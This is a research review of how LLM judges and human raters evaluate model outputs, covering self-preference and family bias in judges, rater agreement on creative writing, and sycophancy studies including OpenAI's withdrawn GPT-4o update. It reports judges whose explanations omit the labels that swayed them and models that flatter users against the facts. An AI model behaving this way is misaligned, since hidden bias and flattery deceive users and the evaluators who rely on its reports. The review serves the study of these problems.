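The results for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct show why the subtraction matters. If anything, Qwen underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold figure was 54.5%. Comparing only the two models' judgements would suggest mild favouritism, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%.

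Bias remained in other models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct overrated itself by 2.6 points, and a version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs overrated itself by 4.8. Chen and colleagues removed the reasoning traces first, so the judge saw only final answers. Their bias scores were far higher for small models, at 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

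The DBG score depends on how evenly matched the two models are, because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. A bias of 0.4 in log-odds adds about 10 points when the answers are equally good, but less than 4 when the judge's own answer is already ahead by 2. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave itself 12.4% against the much stronger QwQ-32B, where the gold figure was 7.6%. This excess is also 4.8 points, but it is about 0.54 in log-odds, compared with 0.19 for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

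The gold judgments are also only a proxy. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% from human annotators, but they matched the annotators on only 74% of individual pairs. If the three gold judges have similar preferences to one of the models being compared, the subtraction removes part of the bias it is meant to measure.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested judges on pairs of answers of about equal quality. To find these pairs, they had GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro give answers from 20 models scores out of 10, and kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline, measured on comparisons that didn't include the judge's answers, to account for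 general preferences in style and position. They found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. Asking judges to compare answers on several separate dimensions reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Is the judge biased or just unsure?

Even with reliable gold judgments, a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad can appear to favour its own. Suppose a weak model's answers should win 8% of comparisons, but the model picks winners at random when it judges them. It will choose its own answers about 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 42 points without any preference for them. The smallest Qwen model's score of 41.7 points could have arisen similarly.

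Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this, which they call the evaluator quality baseline. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured the probability that the judge would still vote for it. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the reference on that prompt, and measured the judge's vote again:

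excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer)

A judge that is merely unsure will make both mistakes equally often. The researchers applied the test to reproductions of four earlier studies, with a total of 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

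The reduction varied widely between tasks and judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the bias fell by 99% on average. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts it fell by 79%, and several judges kept much more than a fifth of their original bias, as the table shows (in percentage points).

| Judge on AlpacaEval | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
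| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5 | 22.9 |

The 79% is a plain average of each judge's percentage reduction, and judges whose apparent bias ended slightly below zero count as having reductions of more than 100%. Over half of Gemma's apparent bias remained, so the overall figure of 10.4% is a poor guide to any particular judge on open-ended work.

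The table also helps to resolve a disagreement about whether larger models are less biased. Chen and colleagues concluded that they are, and larger Qwen models do vote less often for their own losing answers. But they also vote much less often for other models' losing answers, so self-preference, rather than general error, accounts for a greater share of the votes they still cast for their own. A larger judge may therefore be more accurate overall but also more partial to its own answers.

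The baseline can make the excess too large or too small. Two answers that both lost to the reference needn't be equally bad, so some of the excess could be a correct judgment that the judge's own answer was better. Answers are also matched only on whether they lost, not on who wrote them. If a substitute comes from the judge's own family, the baseline will include any preference for related models, and the excess will be too small. For open-ended tasks, language models also decide which answer lost.

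Having the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced the bias in some of Roytburg and colleagues' tests but increased it for Qwen models.

### Keeping the candidate and changing the judge

Another way to separate answer quality from a judge's preference for related models is to compare how different judges rate the same candidate. Awuni and colleagues did this with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Every family judged every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures preference for the judge's family rather than for its own outputs.

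The average support that judge j gives candidate c has three parts that matter here:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

The 0.5 is an even split, b(c) is the candidate's general strength, and γ(j, c) is the extra support that this judge gives it. One way to measure family bias is to compare the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with the other judges' support for Qwen. This removes b(c) because the candidate is the same throughout. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other candidates leaves b(c) in the difference, so a strong family will look biased and a weak one will look fair.

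| Family | Support from its own judge | Own family minus other candidates | Own judge minus other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The last column shows the same bias in Qwen and Yi, although the third column makes Qwen look very biased and Yi perfectly fair. Yi's judge gave Yi less than half the votes because Yi's answers were weaker, but that was still more than the other judges gave it.

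Across the four families, the advantage averaged 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. This slightly overstates what a developer gains by choosing a related judge over a neutral one, because some of the "other judges" are related to the candidate's opponent and so support the candidate less. Support from judges related to neither model averages 50% by symmetry. Support from judges in the candidate's own family averaged 55.1%, so the advantage over a neutral judge is about 5 points.

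Even 5 points matters when models are close. In AlpacaEval's top ten in May 2026, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points.

The true preference could also be larger. The judges often chose an answer by its position, and 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the researchers swapped the order. Each reversed pair counts as a tie, which hides any family preference in it. The advantage was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but this isn't a better estimate because those pairs are a selected group that overrepresents the steadier judges.

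To check whether quality explained the effect, Awuni and colleagues used 248 comparisons on which two human annotators had agreed. Adding the human verdict to the regression barely changed the same-family coefficient, from 0.370 to 0.382. This is good evidence that the advantage isn't simply due to better writing, although the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they saw, so they may have missed small differences.

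The study also tested familiarity by recording how predictable each answer was to each judge. The typical probability a judge gave to a word fragment was about 50% in a related model's answer and about 25% in an unrelated model's answer. Adding this difference to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

Familiarity therefore accounts for much of the statistical association, but it may not cause the preference. A shared standard of good writing would make a related model's answers both more predictable and more likely to be preferred. Settling the question would require varying the predictability of answers without changing their quality. The familiarity measure also covers only the first 400 characters of each answer.

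### Blind verdicts and authorship labels

In an August 2026 study by Chae and colleagues, ten recent models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one. Because the sentences were ready-made, no selection carried the prose style of the model that chose it. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

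Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for each selector's quality and each judge's severity, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, whose ratings mostly fell on two adjacent scores.

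Some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down, even though the average effect was near zero. When the researchers let the effect differ between judges, the average was again not significant, but the effect varied a lot. The study also doesn't show whether self-preference would vanish for finished stories, where a judge has style to respond to. Chae and colleagues count the result as evidence against familiarity, reasoning that a judge should find its own selections the most familiar. But they didn't measure how predictable the selections were to each judge, and text that another author wrote may not be any easier to predict because the judge chose it.

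The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and showed them to it again, labelling each as either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Half of the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another model's, and its true author made no detectable difference to the score.

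Compared with the blind ratings, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under the "other" label.

A smaller experiment also tested the effect of labels, using written research proposals whose style a neutral model had evened out. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but slightly lowered its feasibility score. Ordinary leaderboards hide the author's name, so this bias shouldn't affect them. It could matter in a system that asks a model to review its own drafts, because the request identifies the author.

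### Why a judge's explanation is a poor audit

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether a judge's explanations reveal such biases. It used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The researchers added invented labels about who wrote each text or when, then swapped the labels and asked the models to judge again.

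On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled as dating from 2025 and the other as dating from 1950. When the labels were swapped, it chose that answer 42% of the time. On the stories, labelling one as written by a human and the other as written by a language model shifted the verdicts towards the "human" story by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. The judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations, and justified their verdicts by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

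*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and found a few exceptions. On factual questions, 46% of Gemma 3-27B's explanations and 57% of Qwen3-235B's mentioned the dates, yet the labels still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. On stories, none of Gemma's explanations and only 5% of Qwen's mentioned the dates, although the shifts were nearly as large. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points, and none of its explanations for those verdicts mentioned the dates.

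Using a label can be reasonable. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert's answer may be more reliable. That defence is weaker for stories, and it doesn't explain why the judges' explanations omit the labels. The judges were asked for only a brief reason, so longer explanations might mention the labels more often. But if an explanation omits a label stated plainly in the prompt, an evaluator can't expect it to reveal a preference for familiar phrasing or for a related model's work.

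### A shared taste without a shared developer

For claims about transfer, the most important link between a judge and the model it scores may be that both were trained using similar preference data, which their names don't reveal. A developer may train a model against a reward model as well as with RLVR. If another company trained its judge on data similar to the reward model's, such as the same public votes or verdicts from the same popular model, the judge and the reward model may favour the same qualities. The trained model will then score well with a judge that has no connection to its developer.

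The closest experimental evidence comes from another part of Li and colleagues' study, where they had each judge choose the better of two responses and trained students on those choices using direct preference optimization. The students learned what the judge liked without imitating text the judge had written. Their leakage score averaged 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval), compared with 23.6% for students trained on the judge's own answers.

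This suggests that a model can acquire a judge's taste from its preferences alone, though the effect is small and the paper gives no margin of error. The experiment also used no separate reward model, and the same judge supplied the preferences and graded the result. Two models that only learned from similar data would probably share less of their taste. But a developer may train against a reward model for much longer, giving the trained model more opportunity to pick up the reward model's quirks. The net effect of these differences is unknown.

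When Chen and colleagues trained two different models on the same dataset, each showed less self-preference in judging its own answers against the other's. One likely reason is that the models had become more alike. If so, each might now favour the other over a third model that had not been trained on that data, and a test for self-preference would miss this bias.

Comparing a model with its predecessor usually cancels a judge's bias towards related models, but not its bias towards a style the new model learned in between. If a developer adds RLVR on mathematics and a round of preference training at the same time, and an outside judge then prefers the new model's essays, training against the reward model may simply have made the new model write what this judge favours. Excluding judges from the developer's model family would not rule this out. This risk is smaller when RLVR supplies the only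 reward.

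## What can stand in for a right answer when the task is writing?

Calling a verdict biased implies that another verdict would have been right. For a mathematics problem, the reference answer shows which verdict is right. A short story has no reference answer, so researchers have used four substitutes: the preferences of ordinary readers, the judgments of trained writers, popularity online, and scores against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Because these often conflict, a judge can look accurate by one standard and biased by another.

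### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared how trained and ordinary readers judged the same kind of passages. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, and three language models imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers then chose between human and AI passages, never judging their own, as did 516 college-educated readers recruited online. The researchers didn't tell either group which passages came from a model.

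Trained and ordinary readers reached opposite verdicts on passages that the models wrote from a prompt with samples of the author's work. For writing quality, the odds ratio in favour of the AI text was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among ordinary readers. Each ratio divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's, which squares the AI passage's odds and makes the preferences look stronger than they were. The ratios correspond to AI win rates of about 27% with trained readers and 57% with ordinary readers.

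The groups also gave different reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed explanations from what appears to be the same experiment. Ordinary readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. Trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

Ordinary readers are the better standard for a model that writes for a general audience, but they may overlook faults that would tire them over a whole book. Trained writers notice more of the craft, but they have absorbed the taste of their training programmes. They may also have been reacting partly to signs of machine authorship. The more confidently a detection program classed a passage as AI-written, the less often they chose it, and features such as the density of clichés explained about 16% of that effect.

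But after the researchers trained GPT-4o on an author's complete works, its passages won an estimated 58% of quality comparisons with trained readers and 70% with ordinary ones, so the readers were not simply hostile to AI. The result also shows that labeling the human text as the better one is unreliable. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) used such labels for stories, and its annotators did find the human story more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. But the labels would be wrong more often than right for the passages GPT-4o wrote after training, and they can't be used to rank two models against each other.

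A language-model judge's scores may predict experts' preferences on one quality but only ordinary readers' preferences on another. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) had a model score texts for novelty and for "pragmaticality", roughly whether an expression makes sense in its context. The novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts and crowd readers, but the pragmaticality scores predicted only the crowd's. The researchers suggest that the two groups may differ in which expressions they recognise as out of place. A developer who validated this judge only on crowd readers would not have noticed that its pragmaticality scores failed to predict experts' preferences.

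### Upvotes as labels

Online votes are a cheap way to collect many more preferences. On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with nearly 19 million subscribers, users post stories in reply to prompts and upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these votes into 2,480 test pairs and 43,827 training pairs, treating the story with more upvotes in each pair as the better one.

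Raw upvotes also depend on when a story appeared, because earlier stories have more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the winner had appeared later than the loser. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until the longer story won in half of them.

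A small reward model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. One trained with the timing rule but without the length correction reached 70%, but it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

Filtering upvotes doesn't ensure that voters compared the stories carefully. A voter may have read only one of the two, or may be rewarding a familiar contributor. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social motives influence upvotes and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. In the 50 pairs they read themselves, the winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. These are merits in a short story on a forum, but a judge trained on such votes might give a low score to a quiet ending that suits a different kind of story.

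Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge without special training, agreeing with Reddit upvotes on 73% of pairs, while the best reward models trained on LitBench reached 78%. The model in *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later reached 80.7%. That score measures how well the model predicts Reddit votes, although the paper describes LitBench's preferences as "expert-annotated", which suggests agreement with literary experts.

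The accuracy also fell on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked them with their reward model, and showed the highest- and lowest-ranked story for each prompt to 46 crowd workers. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%, a modest lead for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. LitBench is still used to test judges, for example in *EnGRICH* (2026).

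### What a rubric settles

A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrower ones. This works well when a criterion asks whether something specific is present. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional tasks rather than fiction, two experts checking responses against such criteria agreed with a kappa of 0.589, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two best language-model judges did about as well, at 0.60.

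Criteria for stories leave more room for interpretation. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) took its criteria from narrative theory, and three annotators applied them to 200 stories. Each annotator's scores for whether a story was logical correlated at only 0.17 to 0.31 with the median of the other two. For narrativity, the correlations were 0.43 to 0.53. The annotators disagreed even about whether a story began in a settled state or in the middle of a disruption.

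A shared rubric can also make readers agree, because it sets in advance which qualities count. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers applied a Korean writing rubric to essays by students and by four language models. Every reader scored every model higher than the students on average, by 9 to 31 points, although the readers ranked the models differently. The models' essays may have been better, or they may only have fitted the rubric better, and adding readers who use the same rubric wouldn't show which.

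Wei and colleagues try to avoid a single rubric by having their reward model write criteria for each prompt. A scary story might call for atmosphere and a plot twist, and a greeting card for warmth and brevity. This is sensible, but a language model now both sets the standard and applies it, so any preferences it shares with the model under test can bias the criteria as well as the scores.

### Comparing texts without obvious mistakes

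Judges may do well on ordinary benchmarks because many losing answers contain errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and several universities, tested this with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts in eight broad genres, from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

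Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant original and good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts had no other obvious difference, such as a large gap in length.

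The researchers then tested three kinds of scorer. Standard reward models produce a score directly, reasoning reward models write out an analysis first, and zero-shot judges are general-purpose language models with no training for the task. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each kind agreed with the annotators, averaged across the paper's results for individual models.

| Scorer | Models | English | Chinese |
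|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Zero-shot judges | 14 | 55.5 | 52.0 |
| Reasoning reward models | 3 | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Best reasoning reward model | 1 | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The paper's abstract reports 81.8% for reasoning reward models in general, but that is one model's score in English, where the other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%. Reasoning didn't consistently help the zero-shot judges, and in LitBench it lowered the accuracy of trained reward models from 78% to 72%. The best model's success could therefore come from something other than reasoning, such as its training data.

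Some judges were not simply guessing, even though the average was near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 65.7% of English pairs and 62.7% of Chinese ones. OpenAI's o3 agreed on only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below half to be chance, so it must have favoured something that the annotators marked down. That may have been formatting, since many judges favour Markdown and the annotators' guidelines gave low scores to texts that follow a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph.

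The benchmark's English pairs are less closely matched for length than the paper claims. The preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). Two of the four standard reward models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error. The paper also emphasizes differences between genres, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on scripts, but those percentages appear to come from only 25 and 23 pairs.

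The main result still holds despite these problems. Most off-the-shelf judges agreed poorly with trained annotators once the obvious errors were gone. But the annotators are only one group of readers, and how well any judge could match them depends on how much people disagree.

### How well could a perfect judge do?

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two readers make the same choice. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts it for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

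α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the study of reasoning models' stories, two readers agreed 53.8% of the time, averaged over its questions. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so alpha is about 0.08, close to the published 0.070. The same rubric had produced an alpha of about 0.72 on an earlier set of stories that differed more in quality. Alpha therefore depends on the texts as well as the readers, and a low value doesn't prove that the readers were careless.

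Raw agreement also limits how often any judge can match an individual reader. Suppose that each reader backs the majority view of a pair with probability p. Two readers agree if both back it or both reject it, so:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.538

p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × 0.538 − 1)) ≈ 0.64

A judge that always gave the majority view would match a single reader's vote only 64% of the time, so scoring it against individual votes would count the other 36% as errors.

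The calculation assumes that readers choose independently and that p is the same for every reader and every pair. It also uses the majority choice of a large population, not of the seven people in the study. Letting p vary between pairs lowers the ceiling. If readers split evenly on three quarters of the pairs and 78% to 22% on the rest, two readers would still agree 53.8% of the time, but a perfect judge would match a reader only 57% of the time.

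The ceiling on how often a judge can match individual readers is higher when those readers agree more with each other. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among ordinary readers for the prompted AI passages. If chance agreement is 50%, the same reasoning gives ceilings of about 82% and 64%. A judge that matches individual readers 64% of the time might therefore be as good as possible for ordinary readers but mediocre for trained ones.

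Scoring the judge against a panel's majority raises the ceiling on agreement, because combining labels removes some of the variation between individual annotators (*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, 2026). In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), for example, two experts agreed on 58% of comparisons between research reports, which implies a ceiling of 70%. The judge matched individual experts 68% of the time and the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a judge checking predicted story endings matched individual annotators 62.9% of the time and their agreed label 68.3% of the time.

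A small panel is still an imperfect standard. If 64% of all readers prefer one of two texts, the majority of a seven-reader panel will share that preference only about 78% of the time. Even a judge that always picked the population's preference would therefore disagree with the panel on more than a fifth of such pairs.

If LitBench's crowd workers disagreed as much as the readers in the story study, a perfect judge would have matched about 64% of their choices. The reward model's 57% would then be fairly good, but Claude's performance at chance would still be poor. Disagreement between readers also can't explain the low score of the story study's judge, which matched the panel's majority in only 30% of the DeepSeek pairs, far below 78% and even below the 50% expected from guessing.

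### Noise or taste

The ceiling depends only on how many readers take each side. The split could come from noise, where one story in each pair is better and every reader has a 64% chance of recognising it. It could also come from taste, where 64% of readers consistently prefer one story in each pair and 36% prefer the other. Both produce the same raw agreement, alpha and ceiling.

A win rate means different things depending on whether readers disagree because of noise or taste. Suppose a new model wins 55% of votes against its predecessor. If disagreement is noise and each reader picks the better story 64% of the time, readers' mistakes have pulled the result towards 50%, and the new model actually wrote the better story in about 68% of pairs. More votes per pair would reveal this. If disagreement is taste, there is no larger improvement to find. The 55% describes how this group of readers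 divided, and another group might divide differently.

Noise can't explain the whole difference between trained and ordinary readers. A group that is worse at recognising quality should give a win rate closer to 50%, not one on the other side of 50%. The prompted AI passages won 27% of comparisons with one group and 57% with the other, so the groups must have valued different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) supports this. It estimated how much weight each reader gave to various features of a text and found two main types of reader. One type, made up largely of lay readers, favoured accessible prose and rich language.

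Disagreement within a group is harder to interpret. Trained readers may agree more because they are better at recognising quality, or because similar courses taught them similar preferences. Ordinary readers' kappa of 0.08 could reflect hasty choices or a wide range of tastes. The most direct test of this would be to show the same readers the same pairs some weeks later. Readers with settled tastes would mostly repeat their choices, while those who were nearly guessing would often reverse them.

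Until researchers know which explanation applies, a single win rate for writing is easy to misread. Of the trained and ordinary readers, one group strongly preferred the human passages and the other mildly preferred the prompted AI ones. A panel with equal numbers of each would have given the AI passages a win rate of about 42%, which suggests a slight preference for the human writers. Doubling the share of ordinary readers would change that figure even if the writing stayed the same. A developer who reports a win rate should say who the readers were, give each group's result separately, and show how much individual readers differed.

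## Is the advice that people and judges prefer good advice?

Unlike a story, advice has consequences that can help show whether it was good. A tenant who asks whether to withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating may end up with working heating or an eviction notice. The outcome comes weeks after any vote and depends on what the tenant does as well as on what the model wrote.

Researchers have measured advice in four ways: which reply people prefer, how experts rate it, whether people follow it, and what happens to them afterwards. These can come apart. Suppose a person follows the advice with probability f, and following it leaves them better off by v than what they would otherwise have done. If ignored advice has no effect, then:

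expected benefit = f × v

An expert who rates the text estimates v. In an invented example, training makes a model's advice more accurate, which raises v from 2.0 to 2.2, but also blunter, which lowers f from 60% to 50%. Experts would prefer the new advice, but its expected benefit falls from 1.2 to 1.1. If v is negative, making the advice more persuasive increases the harm.

### Replies that take the asker's side

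Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the facts don't warrant it. It confounds votes on advice because people may enjoy agreement whether or not it helps them. Style control can't remove it, since "you were right to walk out" and "you were wrong to walk out" are almost the same length.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models on Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Two experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves as the poster and read a reply that either supported or faulted them. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat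 their actions as either justified or unjustified.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. After the live conversations, those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in the journal version, published in *Science* under the same title.

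The live experiment probably overstates the effect of flattery. The comparison model was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "morally unacceptable", so some of the gap may come from people responding to blame. The experiment also measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

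Sycophantic advice looks less harmful when compared with neutral advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that offered several perspectives. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, but the result suggests that part of Cheng and colleagues' effect came from the condemning chatbot.

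Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, who either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or used no chatbot. People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. The time people spent with others didn't change.

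In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it more often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often cited objective advice. An arena would count each choice as a win, regardless of the reason.

### How much agreement people reward

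Making a chatbot more sycophantic doesn't always make people like it more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini without added instructions and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without added instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

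The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 each use one for feedback on their own emails. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. However, a language model graded them, and with about 50 writers per version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

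*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that a sycophantic adviser can still be useful. In the experiment, 1,510 people each made ten decisions, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for up to four minutes with a chatbot that imitated ordinary consumer products. The chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's initial leaning.

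Even so, the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chats would push people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the chats improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The likely reason is that the remaining considerations included something people had overlooked. Participants converged less with a more sycophantic version of the chatbot, which they also found less useful and less enjoyable.

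These studies look contradictory until one compares what each set against the more agreeable AI.

| Study | More agreeable AI | Less agreeable AI | Users' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to justify the user's actions | Told to condemn them | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Told to affirm the user's views | Told to be neutral or to challenge them | More agreeable |
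| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary model | Told to put accuracy first | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Told to be sycophantic | Ordinary model | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to boost the user's confidence | Imitation of an ordinary chatbot | Less agreeable |

The pattern is consistent with people preferring more agreeable advice up to about the level of today's chatbots, with the preference levelling off or falling beyond that. The tasks differ too much to be sure, since people may want more support in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment decision. But if the pattern holds, a model that training has made franker than its rivals will lose votes as a result, while one that has become more flattering than today's chatbots may gain few.

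People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. Yet Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the other model. Evaluators could therefore learn more by asking voters separately whether a reply took their side than by assuming that voters had already allowed for this.

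### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had passed the company's usual tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

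The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

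OpenAI also used user approval to decide whether to release the model. In a trial with a small share of users, the new version did well on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. It also generally did well on automated evaluations, but none of those that guided the release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

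This is the clearest public case of a developer training on approval and then mistaking the resulting approval for an improvement. But it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, so we don't know how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused.

### When people have to use the advice

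A model that can produce the right answer can still fail to help the person asking. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors. One described a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

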